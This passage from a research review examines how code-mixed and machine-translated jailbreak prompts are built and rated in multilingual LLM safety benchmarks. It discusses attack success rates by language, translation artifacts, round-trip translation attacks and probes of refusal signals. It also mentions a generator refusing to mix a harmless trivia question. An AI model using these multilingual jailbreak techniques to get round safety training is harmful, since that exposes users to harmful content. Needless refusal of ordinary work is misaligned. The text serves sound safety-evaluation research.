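The three raters agreed only modestly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.249 for naturalness and 0.312 for understandability, both of which count as "fair". If raters used all five scores equally often, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that two of them gave a sentence the same score 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a full disagreement, so the raters may have been closer than these values suggest. But all three were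 women aged 33 to 39 who had attended private English schools, and a more varied group might have agreed less. Despite the disagreement, an average over 150 sentences can still separate good methods from bad ones.

Kuwanto and colleagues compared code-mixed text that language models wrote with and without guidance from the equivalence constraint. They report in their abstract that the guidance significantly improved quality, but their human fluency ratings do not show an improvement. When the models started from an English sentence, the average rating was 1.36 out of 3 both with and without the guidance. When they started from Hindi, Tamil or Malayalam, it was 1.71 with the guidance and 1.88 without. Using human translations instead of machine ones raised the guided average only to 1.72.

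The starting language made a larger difference than the grammatical theory did. This fits the CodeMixQA ratings, since a model that starts from a Hindi sentence will probably keep Hindi grammar. The models were small and from 2024, so a stronger model might make better use of the theory. For now, real examples seem a better guide than theory for a team that wants natural prompts.

### Can a machine do the rating?

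Human ratings are slow and expensive, so benchmark builders would like a model to do the scoring. Kuwanto and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same instructions as their human raters. Among the nine combinations of model and method that started from an Indian language, the human raters scored unguided Llama 3 highest for fluency (2.14), while GPT-4o-mini ranked it seventh.

*CodeMixBench* (2025), a benchmark with mixes made by random replacement, reports 91.4 percent agreement between a model's scores and a manual review of 20 items per language pair. It calculates agreement as one minus the average percentage difference between the two scores, which is lenient. A judge that gave every sentence 4 out of 5 would reach 90 percent agreement with a person who gave half the sentences 4 and half 5, without distinguishing any sentence from another. Mazumder and Anil conclude that builders have no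 trustworthy score for filtering synthetic mixes.

### Machine mixes that pass for human ones

The strongest evidence that synthetic mixes can sound natural comes from Zeng. Raters found GPT-4's Spanish-English sentences about as natural as tweets, and its Malayalam-English sentences about as natural as YouTube comments. In Malayalam-English, the rater accepted 5.5 percent more of the synthetic sentences than of the human ones. The two Spanish-English raters labeled more of GPT-4's sentences as human-written than of the actual human ones.

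These results come from one Malayalam-English rater and two Spanish-English raters, who had low agreement with each other (kappa below 0.3). Zeng describes the Malayalam-English difference as small and possibly not significant, and calls for more comprehensive human evaluation. The study gives good reason to doubt that machine mixes always sound artificial, but it is too small to show that they sound as natural as human ones.

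GPT-4 also had an easier task than most generators of safety prompts. It received 15 to 50 real comments and could write anything in the same style. Prompts in a safety benchmark usually have to preserve a particular request, and models often produce awkward phrasing when they force new words into an existing sentence.

Even the synthetic sentences that sounded natural differed from the real ones. The real Malayalam-English comments were mostly Malayalam with occasional English words, while GPT-4 often wrote mostly English with occasional Malayalam. Raters accepted both styles, so a synthetic test set could contain only plausible sentences and still represent a style that many users seldom write.

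People who check machine output for errors also accept most of it. Human validators for *CS-FLEURS* (2025), a speech dataset, rejected around 10 percent of the mixed sentences that language models produced across 14 language pairs. The research team expected a higher rejection rate for languages with less training data. Validators can accept a sentence without finding it the most natural phrasing, so this result is compatible with middling scores on a five-point scale.

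Direct comparisons can reveal smaller differences. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (Sterner and Teufel, 2025) paired naturally occurring mixed sentences with slightly altered versions, collecting up to 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 11 language pairs. Bilinguals consistently preferred the natural sentence in every language pair. This finding is compatible with Zeng's result, because the altered sentences were deliberate manipulations, not a language model's best attempt at natural mixing. It also shows that bilinguals share some sense of what a good switch is, even when their scores for individual sentences vary.

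Language models also distinguish natural code-mixed sentences from altered ones. Sterner and Teufel found that larger models more consistently assigned a higher probability to the natural sentence. The difference was greatest where the alteration affected function words, which French raters of CodeMixQA also disliked seeing switched. If a model can detect an unnatural mix, its safety behavior could in principle differ on such text, though these experiments did not test refusals.

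### Words that appear twice

Language models sometimes write a word in one language and then repeat it in the other, as in the invented example "Shanivar Saturday boring hai", where "Shanivar" also means "Saturday". *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (Yoo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions this repetition and cites an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (2024). The earlier paper is not a rating study, and its observation comes from the research team's own analysis of a Korean-English sample. The 2025 citation does not independently confirm it.

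A related fault appears in CodeMixQA, where one Bengali-English question has "for" before a phrase and the Bengali *jonno*, which also means "for", after it. The rater gave the question 3 for naturalness. Not every repetition is an artifact, because bilinguals sometimes repeat a word for emphasis. Neither source shows how common repetition is in safety prompts.

The effect of a repeated word on a safety test would depend on the word. If a generator repeats a harmful word, the tested model has two chances to detect the danger, often one of them in English. The model would then be more likely to refuse, and the test would understate the risk to bilingual users. Repeating a harmless word may only make the request easier to understand, which would slightly increase the chance of a harmful answer.

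### From harmless sentences to harmful prompts

The rated sentences were trivia questions, social media comments and ordinary text from translation collections. Machine mixing may cause different errors in harmful requests, because they often contain slang, insults or indirect wording. Some safety benchmarks, such as *TukaBench*, have native speakers check their examples, but checking whether a sentence is acceptable doesn't measure how close it is to what a bilingual person would have written.

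An unnatural sentence also does not necessarily change a model's response. Raters gave French-English mixes with English grammar an average of 1.09 for naturalness but 4.89 for preserved meaning, so they understood what these awkward sentences asked. A model may understand them too, and refuse or comply as it would with a natural version. Low ratings are therefore evidence of an artifact, but researchers have to test the model's responses to learn whether it distorts the safety gap.

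Hindi raters noticed that many mixed questions were more polished than the English originals. This is harmless in a trivia question, but polishing a harmful prompt could replace slang with formal, direct words, which Yoo, Yang and Lee suspect are easier for safety-trained models to detect. A test could then understate the risk even if raters scored its prompts highly.

The generator may also refuse to mix a prompt. When Winata and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to mix a question about whom a linguist had married, one output was an Urdu sentence declining to answer because the question might concern a private individual. The rater gave it 1 for both naturalness and meaning. Generators have far more reason to refuse harmful prompts than trivia. A refusal left in the test set lowers the measured rate of harmful answers, because it contains no request for the tested model to comply with.

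## Human and machine versions of the same harmful prompts

To learn whether odd wording changes a model's answers, researchers have to compare its answers to human-written and machine-written versions of the same request. Several teams have done this with harmful requests.

Most of these studies compared human and machine versions of prompts translated entirely into another language. Such prompts can contain translationese or lose meaning, and the studies are relevant to code-mixing only through those two faults. Because the prompts don't switch languages, the studies can't show what happens when a machine switches at a point where no bilingual would. Yoo and colleagues ran the only comparison here that involves code-mixing, and GPT-4o did the mixing in both versions.

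### Machine translation against native speakers

The earliest comparison used MultiJail, whose 315 requests Yoo and colleagues later used in their test. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built it for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* from 15 English prompts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a random sample of the translations.

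Deng and colleagues then replaced the human translations with machine ones and repeated the test on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Averaged over the nine languages, the model gave unsafe answers to 11.15 percent of the machine translations and 10.19 percent of the human ones, a difference of about 27 answers over 2,835 translated prompts. The English rate was 0.63 percent, so the measured safety gap was 9.6 points with human translation and 10.5 points, about a tenth larger, with machine translation.

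Deng and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need a native speaker. That seems right, since an attacker only needs some prompts to work. The average is less informative about artifacts, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If machine translation turned 100 safe answers into unsafe ones and 73 unsafe answers into safe ones, the number of unsafe answers would rise by only 27.

The human translations had faults too. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate all 945 MultiJail translations into those languages. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, for a total of 11 percent. In one Bengali prompt, hot-wiring a car had become warming it up, and in another, illegal drugs had become medicine. The human translations probably shared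 some faults with the machine translations they were compared with, which may have made the difference smaller. Prompts originally written in Bengali might have shown a larger difference, in either direction.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy et al., 2025) cites the MultiJail result as a reason to machine-translate all the non-English conversations in its safety test. Across six models, it reports an average attack success rate of 40.9 percent in English and 71.1 percent in Japanese. If machine translation affects how models answer in Japanese, some of that 30-point gap is an artifact. The paper also uses MultiJail's human translations to check the quality of machine translation, but MultiJail covers only one of the six non-English languages in the main results, Arabic.

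### Conversations that people adapt as they go

Translated single questions now seem to get past safety training less often. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. With single questions, only DeepSeek-V3 had a jailbreak rate above 10 percent, at 17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Kiswahili.

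They contrast these rates with 83.49 percent, which they give as the 2023 rate for Kiswahili (Swahili) on MultiJail. That figure can't come from plain translated prompts, for which Deng and colleagues report an average of 14.92 percent over three low-resource languages. Bengali, one of the three, had 28.25 percent, so Swahili can't have exceeded about 16.5 percent. The higher figure presumably comes from a separate test in which each prompt also carried an instruction designed to defeat safety training. Models may well have become safer since 2023, but this contrast exaggerates any improvement.

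Marx and Dunaiski compared automated and human versions of multi-message conversations with a model. In the automated version, a program sent a fixed series of messages translated with Google Translate. In the human version, native speakers corrected the machine translation of the first message, then wrote the rest themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The table shows the share of conversations that produced harmful content.

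| Language | Automated | Human | Difference | Difference minus the English one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.3 points | |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.0 points | +4.7 points |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.7 points | −2.7 points |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.3 points | −3.0 points |
| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +1.0 points | −14.3 points |

Marx and Dunaiski report overall averages of 75.82 percent for prompts translated by people and 59.84 percent for those translated by machine. They conclude that translation quality is the critical factor for success in low-resource languages. If so, machine-translated prompts make models look safer than they are for people who write the language well.

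However, people also raised the rate by 15.3 points in English, where no translation was needed. That gain must come from something else, most obviously from people changing their approach as the conversation went on. Once the English gain is subtracted, only Afrikaans shows a benefit from human wording, and the average over the four African languages is minus 3.8 points. The subtraction is crude, because different people tested each language and the English rate had less room to rise. But it means the 16-point difference between the overall averages can't be read as the effect of translation.

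The two versions also involved different models. The automated rates all correspond to whole numbers of conversations out of 385, or 55 on each of seven models, while people tested only three. The human sessions left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model overall, but also the two most vulnerable ones, so the omissions could have moved the average either way. Individual skill also mattered. Harmful rates for the three isiZulu speakers ranged from 29 to 79 percent, so at least one of them elicited harmful responses less often than the program did. Only one person tested Kiswahili.

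Even the size of the overall difference is uncertain. The 59.84 percent is the plain average of the five automated rates, but the same calculation for the five human rates gives 72.1 percent, not 75.82. On that basis, people did 12.3 points better. The paper's conclusion gives a third figure for the human average, 77.08 percent.

The replies themselves are better evidence for a translation effect. The automated conversations in isiXhosa and isiZulu produced more unrelated and nonsensical output than the others, as one would expect if the prompts had lost meaning. But a model with a weak command of isiXhosa would also produce such output from a perfect prompt.

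Marx and Dunaiski also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and attack success. Correlations that high are hard to get from individual conversations with a yes-or-no outcome, so the figures probably compare averages for whole languages, and the four language averages in the paper give correlations of about this size. A close fit to only four points is weak evidence, and the languages with the worst translations are also those in which models have had the least training text.

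### Two sets of translations, both mixed by a machine

In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, people could not adapt because both sets of prompts were fixed in advance. One set of code-mixed prompts drew on MultiJail's human translations and the other on translations by a language model. GPT-4o scored each response for unsafe content, refusal, and comprehension, which meant relevance to the request.

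| Model | Unsafe, human | Unsafe, machine | Refusal, human | Refusal, machine | Comprehension, human | Comprehension, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.5% | 22.7% | 52.7% | 60.9% | 65.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 23.5% | 54.2% | 67.3% | 67.2% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.2% | 3.2% | 67.0% | 71.8% | 80.3% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 33.6% | 31.8% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 78.1% | 84.3% |
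| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 46.7% | 41.1% | 52.1% | 61.7% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 43.2% | 35.3% | 53.9% | 59.7% | 70.2% | 82.2% |
| Average | 30.4% | 26.2% | 54.2% | 61.6% | 74.4% | 84.7% |

The average unsafe rate was 4.1 points lower with machine translations than with human ones. This shrank the safety gap relative to the English average of 14.2 percent from 16.2 to 12.0 points, or by about a quarter. Yoo and colleagues suspect that the rate fell because the machine translations are formal and direct and lack the slang of the human ones.

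If they are right, the machine versions should be easier to understand, which would raise the rate of harmful answers, and easier to recognise as harmful, which would lower it. The results for GPT-4o fit this. If every unsafe answer came from a prompt the model had understood, it answered 38.7 percent of the understood prompts harmfully with human translations (26.0 divided by 67.2) and 26.9 percent with machine translations. The overall rate fell by less than 3 points because the model understood many more of the machine-translated prompts.

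More refusals could distort this calculation by raising the comprehension score even if the model understood no more than before. The judge apparently counted refusals as relevant responses, since GPT-4o used refusal phrases in 99 percent of its English answers and still scored 89 percent for comprehension.

The results also fit other explanations. For the first set, GPT-4o received ten finished translations of each request. For the second, the model received only the English prompt and translated and mixed it step by step. The second procedure may have kept more English or switched languages at easier points, so the sets may differ in mixing as well as wording. GPT-4o's comprehension score rose by 20 points, the most of any model. If GPT-4o also did the translating, its own wording may have been easy for it to follow.

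Errors in the human translations are another possibility. The human set drew on the MultiJail translations. Zhang and colleagues checked these in three languages and found notable problems or worse in 11 percent. A prompt that combines a correct version of a request with a version that means something else would be hard to understand, with or without slang.

To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to merge both sets of translations using the same instructions and have bilingual people rate the results for formality. Human translators could also write a formal and an informal version of each request. If formality is the cause, the formal human versions should lead to fewer unsafe answers, much as the machine translations did.

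Machine wording had opposite effects in the two comparisons that used fixed prompts. In the 2023 MultiJail test, GPT-3.5 gave slightly more unsafe answers to machine translations than to human ones. In the 2024 mixed-language test, its unsafe rate was 6.8 points lower for machine-worded prompts than for human ones. The two tests used different versions of GPT-3.5, and only the second mixed languages. The tool that produced the wording may also matter, because a dedicated translation system and a language model can leave different artifacts.

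### Translated and local references

An accurate translation can still be a question that few speakers of the language would ask. For example, a question about decorating a house for Thanksgiving is still about Thanksgiving when translated into Swahili, but Swahili speakers writing their own questions would more often mention a local holiday. They would also more often name local groups, places or events in harmful requests.

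Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested the effect of cultural references that ordinary translation leaves out. They turned harmful English prompts into translated templates with blanks. A language model filled the blanks with generic terms for one set of prompts and with references to the culture of the language's speakers for another. Because a machine made both sets, the study doesn't compare human and machine wording. Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages gave the prompts an average of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness.

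The table shows average attack success rates for prompts based on HarmBench, an English safety benchmark. The translated and localized averages cover up to 60 languages.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
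| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Many templates had no suitable local reference, so these averages don't cover exactly the same requests. To account for this, Neuwinger and colleagues also ran a paired test. Local references lowered attack success for five of seven models on HarmBench and for six of seven on a second set of prompts, but raised it for Apertus-8B and an instruction-tuned Olmo model. For most models, prompts with generic references therefore slightly overstate the failure rate that local ones would produce.

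A further comparison kept the wording fixed and changed only the reference. Requests with generic and local references succeeded about equally often, but the successes were mostly on different requests. Of the requests that succeeded in at least one version, only 40% to 45% succeeded in both. Roughly 26% succeeded only in the local version, so a benchmark with only generic references would have missed them.

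The one-point difference on MultiJail is an average, so human and machine translations could be failing on largely the same prompts or on quite different ones. Which of these is true matters to a developer who wants to fix particular failures or know which topics are risky for bilingual users.

Neuwinger and colleagues also had a machine paraphrase the templates within each language. The paraphrases succeeded more often than the main template for all seven models on one of the two prompt sets, by up to 3.7 points, but not on HarmBench. So rewording a prompt can change the rate about as much as replacing human translations with machine ones did in the two fixed-prompt comparisons. Researchers who test only one human and one machine version of each request can't easily separate the effect of the machine from ordinary variation in wording.

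### Separating the prompt from the language

Llama-3.3-70B failed more often on the original English prompts than on translated ones (13.0 percent against 5.3). Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal in several commercial models, and their study offers the best reason to think that translation artifacts have only a small effect. They sent the MultiJail prompts to 16 models, most of them at several sampling settings, making 61 configurations. They collected ten answers to each prompt in each of ten languages, or 1.9 million responses in total, and used GPT-5.2 to score them for safety.

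They analysed the scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam board can use it to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question, and to find questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group of equally able students. Here, the models are the students and the prompts are the questions. The probability of a safe answer is

σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

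where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), a curve that turns any number into a probability. The other symbols stand for the following:

- θ (theta) is the model's general robustness, and δ (delta) adjusts it for the language.
- β (beta) is the prompt's difficulty in English, meaning how hard it is to answer safely.
- γ (gamma) is the difficulty that a language adds to all prompts.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after everything else has been accounted for.
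- α (alpha) controls how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose α is 1, the model's robustness is 3 and the prompt's difficulty is 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is then σ(3), or 95 percent. In a language with a γ of 0.5, the chance falls to 92 percent. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in that language, it falls to 62 percent.

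Raising every prompt's τ by the same amount would have the same effect as raising γ, so the model needs a constraint to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, a statistical assumption pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a different value.

They then compared τ with translation quality. Automatic quality scores correlated with τ at about −0.10, so better translations had slightly smaller prompt-specific gaps. They say that translation quality explains about 1 percent of the variance in τ, which is the square of that correlation. The native speakers' ratings correlated even more weakly with τ, at −0.01. If bad translation were the main reason why particular prompts succeed in some languages and fail in English, these correlations should be much stronger.

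English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family and all four from DeepSeek. Together, the Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of the English prompts and 12.3 percent of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the language doesn't seem to explain this difference. In an audit of Grok's answers, a judge attributed only 2.2 percent to such a failure, and removing those answers changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also examined 300 prompt-response pairs by hand and found detailed compliance in English but short refusals in the low-resource languages.

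The reversal also appeared on XSafety, a second dataset, which was translated with Google Translate. English was the least safe language there for 22 of 53 configurations. Eight Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal and eight GPT configurations now did, so it depends on the prompts as well as the model.

### What the 1 percent leaves out

Translation quality can explain little of the variance in τ when most translations are good, even if the bad ones change τ a lot. Suppose that a bad translation adds 1 to a prompt's τ, and that the variance from all other causes is 1. If 4 percent of the translations are bad, as in the three languages that native speakers checked, quality explains 3.7 percent of the variance. If half are bad, it explains 20 percent, although each bad translation has the same effect.

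If every translation is equally bad, quality can't explain any of the variation between prompts. The damage is then counted in γ, the difficulty of the language as a whole, and not in τ. Translationese may work like this, since a translation system that writes too formally will probably do so in most prompts. The 1 percent therefore covers only faults that vary from prompt to prompt, and the effect of faults that all the prompts share could still be large.

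Translations rated poor or unintelligible had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for those rated good or excellent. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with extreme values, where chance alone would have produced about two. These errors made the models look less safe. One likely reason is that they hid the harmful request, and a model has no reason to refuse what it reads as a harmless question. Only 43 percent of the answers to the Bengali prompt about warming up a car counted as safe. Mistranslation can't be the whole explanation, because the same request had nearly as high a τ in Thai (7.9, against 8.2 in Bengali), and the Thai translation is not among the six.

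Quality ratings can also miss differences that matter to a reader. Zhang and colleagues took 30 translations with perfect ratings but extreme values of τ, and asked native speakers what might be different about them. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of those, the request came across differently, for example as less threatening, more formal or more casual than in English. The sample is small, but it suggests a faithful translation can still change how a request sounds.

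Zhang and colleagues offer two further arguments against artifacts. They write that if translated prompts were stranger to the models than the English ones, the models should be less safe outside English, but 22 configurations were least safe in English. This assumes that strange wording always makes a model less safe. It could also make requests harder to understand or their harm more obvious. Either effect would lower the unsafe rate in other languages, so English would look worst even for a model that was equally safe in all of them. The short refusals that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that the models understood the requests, but they are not evidence against the wording having made the harm more obvious.

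Their other argument is that all the models were given the same translations, so artifacts shouldn't cause a reversal in only some model families. This is harder to answer, and it makes artifacts unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the same wording change can affect models differently. In the test by Yoo and colleagues, replacing human translations with machine ones lowered Mistral's unsafe rate by 7.9 points and left Claude's almost unchanged.

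### From translation to mixing

The findings of Zhang and colleagues apply only partly to code-mixing. They are good evidence that ordinary differences in translation quality don't explain most prompt-specific failures. In a benchmark that mixes good translations, isolated mistranslations therefore probably cause few of the failures, though they are still worth checking for.

However, many synthetic mixes are worse than the MultiJail translations. In the ratings by Hamed and colleagues, 35 percent of the sentences made by dictionary replacement fell below "I can guess the meaning", while native speakers judged only 4 percent of the MultiJail translations poor or unintelligible. The scales differ, but the gap is wide enough to make the 1 percent a poor guide to prompts made by dictionary replacement. A generator that switches languages in unnatural places will tend to do so in every prompt,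 and the model's γ would include this shared fault. Quality scores for whole translations cannot detect it, because translated prompts contain no switches.

Some models are less safe in English than in other languages, so replacing some English words in a prompt with words from another language could lower the unsafe rate. A negative safety gap on mixed prompts therefore wouldn't prove that the model had failed to understand them.

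A direct test would need harmful requests written in mixed language by bilingual people, and machine-mixed versions of the same requests. None of the studies in this section has such pairs. Even for single languages, Zhang and colleagues write that no existing safety dataset is fully native-written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. They mention that LinguaSafe, a 12-language benchmark, includes some native-written prompts, but those have no matching versions in the other languages. In the two comparisons with fixed prompts, machine translation raised the unsafe rate by one point in one and lowered it by four in the other. Neither figure includes the effect of unnatural switching between languages.

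## Experiments that vary how the mixed prompt is built

Researchers can learn about artifacts without human-written mixes by building the same request in several ways and comparing a model's answers, as three studies from 2026 did. All three used only machine-built prompts, so their results show how much a measured safety gap depends on the construction method, but not which method comes closest to what bilingual people write.

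### Translating three times instead of once

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, took 385 harmful English prompts from the public AdvBench collection and produced four versions of each in 18 languages. The standard version is one pass through Google Translate. For the second, which they call translationese, they translated the prompt into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again. For the third, they translated a few words and left the rest in English, and for the fourth, they rewrote the full translation in another alphabet. They tested three small open models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

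The extra round trip had its largest effects in Korean and Hindi. Attack success on Aya rose from 14 percent for Korean prompts translated once to 51 percent for those translated three times. On Llama, the Hindi rate rose from 15 to 48 percent. These increases of 37 and 33 points are far larger than the effect in the comparisons with human translations, where machine wording changed the average by one to four points.

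They are also the two most extreme results from three models and 18 languages. Ifebi and colleagues report that the translationese rate was consistently higher in languages with a moderate amount of training text, but they describe the standard and translationese versions as the closest pair of the four, so the typical effect must be much smaller than 37 points.

Google Translate produced both versions, so the comparison measures the effect of two more translation steps, not the difference between translated and native wording. It may not isolate even that effect. In Ifebi and colleagues' French example, the outputs of the first and third steps of the chain differ only by one dropped *à* ("to"). The standard French version differs much more from both, because it uses one French noun for two different English ones. Google Translate evidently gave two translations of the same English sentence,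 perhaps because only one copy ended in a full stop. If this happened often, some of the difference between the two conditions comes from the first translation rather than the round trip.

### More natural wording or a changed request?

Ifebi and colleagues suggest that round trips move the phrasing toward "naturalistic surface forms", which make the harm harder for a model to detect. If they are right, ordinary machine-translated prompts understate the risk to people who write the language natively. If the round trip instead damages the prompt, the higher rate is an artifact of that damage.

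Their description suggests that the condition damages the prompt. They write that it introduces "semantic drift", a gradual change of meaning, and that the result has the surface statistics of machine-translated text.

Research on translation gives their interpretation a little support. According to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), round-trip translation replaces wording with more frequent forms and removes traces of individual style. Readers may well find frequent wording natural. *Lost in Translationese?* (2023) tried an English-French-English round trip to make human-translated English less translation-like.

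But the last step in building the Korean and Hindi prompts is a translation from English, which can reintroduce English structures. The shift to frequent wording is also doubtful evidence of naturalness, because *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026) lists normalisation among the usual causes of translationese, along with simplification and interference from the source language.

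Round-trip text isn't a very good model of translationese either. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019), a classifier built with round-trip text separated original French from human translations with an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.81 for one built with one-way machine translation. The condition labeled "translationese" may therefore reproduce translationese only partly.

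A change of meaning is at least as plausible as better phrasing. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) shows errors compounding over three Turkish-English round trips. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that repeated translation lost more factual content when it passed through languages with non-Latin scripts, a group that includes Korean and Hindi. Those chains are longer than the one in *Minionese*, though, and some use language models to translate. Google Translate is steadier. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that repeated round trips through Google Translate can settle early on a fixed wording, and a prompt that settled after one step would be the same after three.

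Native speakers could settle the question by rating both versions blind, for naturalness and for whether the request is still the same. Ifebi and colleagues report no such ratings. Their human reviewers checked only that each harmful prompt and its benign twin, written by GPT-5.4, had the same structure and length in English. Until someone collects the ratings, the Korean and Hindi results are evidence that an extra round trip can change a measured rate a great deal, but the reason is unknown.

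### Answers that count as successful attacks

The scoring may be part of the reason. Ifebi and colleagues translate each non-English answer into English and run it through WildGuard, a safety classifier. They count the attack as a success unless WildGuard labels the answer a refusal. So if a model misreads a garbled question as one about gardening and answers that, its answer counts as a successful attack.

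Ifebi and colleagues remove incoherent answers, but their filter checks only an answer's form. An answer passes if it has at least 20 characters, most of them valid, and a language detector identifies it as English or the target language. A fluent translation of the prompt passes, as does a fluent answer to the wrong question. Nearly all answers passed in every condition, which shows that the models wrote recognisable language but not that they understood the prompt. Ifebi and colleagues nevertheless take the high pass rate as confirmation that the differences in attack success reflect genuine safety failures.

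Non-refusals can also differ in how harmful they are. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested the same Llama and Qwen models on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts that often involve long role-play. For both models, non-refusals in English had an average harmfulness score of 73 out of 100. In other languages, the average was 51 for Llama and 55 for Qwen, probably because the models followed the role-play less competently and a length limit cut off more of their answers. AdvBench prompts are short and direct, so the drop in harmfulness may be smaller there, but a study that counts every non-refusal equally would not measure it.

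Some of the rates in *Minionese* are also hard to reconcile. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use the Latin alphabet, so rewriting them in Latin letters should change little. Yet Qwen's rate fell from 75 percent to zero for Yoruba and from 90 percent to zero for Scottish Gaelic. Ifebi and colleagues also place these two results 38 and 44 points below the English rate, although two rates of zero should be the same distance below it. The paper does not explain the difference, which is a reason for caution about individual figures.

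### What the models represent internally

The highest rates come from languages with very little training text. Llama refused none of the fully translated Yoruba prompts and 3 percent of the Zulu ones. Such rates could mean that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway, or that it hardly understands the prompt.

Ifebi and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They trained each probe to distinguish harmful prompts from their benign twins in one language, using activations from one layer of the model. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

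Ifebi and colleagues sort the languages into four tiers by the amount of available training text. For the first three tiers, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. Tier 3 includes Swahili, in which Qwen failed to refuse 96 percent of the translated prompts and Aya 95 percent. The activations therefore carried information about the harm even though these two models rarely refused. The researchers call this subthreshold activation, meaning that the signal exists but is too weak to trigger a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, both in Tier 4, AUC approached chance in the late layers of all three models, which suggests that the distinction between harmful and harmless had largely disappeared.

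A high AUC is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for harmful prompts mostly learn two shortcuts, the typical phrasing of instructions and alarming words. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.5 percent of the original AdvBench test prompts correctly. When the harmful content was replaced with harmless content in the same sentence structure, the probe classified only 20.6 percent correctly and labelled the rest harmful.

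The benign twins in *Minionese* have the same structure as the harmful prompts, so a probe can't use structure to tell them apart. It could still memorise the words that differ, and so separate the Swahili prompts even if the model didn't represent one set as dangerous. The near-chance results for Yoruba and Zulu are more informative. If a probe can't separate the twins even by vocabulary, the model has probably not retained what distinguishes them. In that case, when the model doesn't refuse a prompt in those languages, it is more likely to have misunderstood the request than to have understood it and complied.

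For each language, Ifebi and colleagues also estimated the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and measured its angle to the English direction. At 0 degrees the two directions are the same, and at 90 degrees they are unrelated. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees in Tier 1 and 85 to 90 in Tier 4. They infer that harmful prompts in low-resource languages fail to activate a refusal mechanism tuned to English. The angles are consistent with this, but poor estimates of the directions could also produce angles near 90 degrees, and the estimates are presumably worst where the probes perform near chance. Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational.

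The published probe results also cover only standard translations, so they can't explain why the round trip raised the Hindi rate or what happens inside a model when it processes a mixed prompt.

### Only the harmful words change language

To make the code-mixed version, Ifebi and colleagues translate only the stretch of words in each harmful prompt that differs from its benign twin, and leave the rest in English. If the twins were "Saturday is boring from that perspective" and "Saturday is pleasant from that perspective", the first would become "Saturday is *neeras* from that perspective".

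One of their published examples is harmless. The English is "Write a letter encouraging peace and support toward a specific group or individual", and the mix with Japanese is:

*Write a letter 励ます平和そしてサポト向かって a specific group or individual*

The Japanese words follow English order, so the verb for "encouraging" comes before its object, "peace", although a Japanese verb normally comes after its object. No particle marks the object, and the word for "support" lacks its long-vowel mark. The choice of words to translate is also partly accidental, since "toward" is in Japanese only because the harmful twin has "towards" and the program treats the extra letter as a difference.

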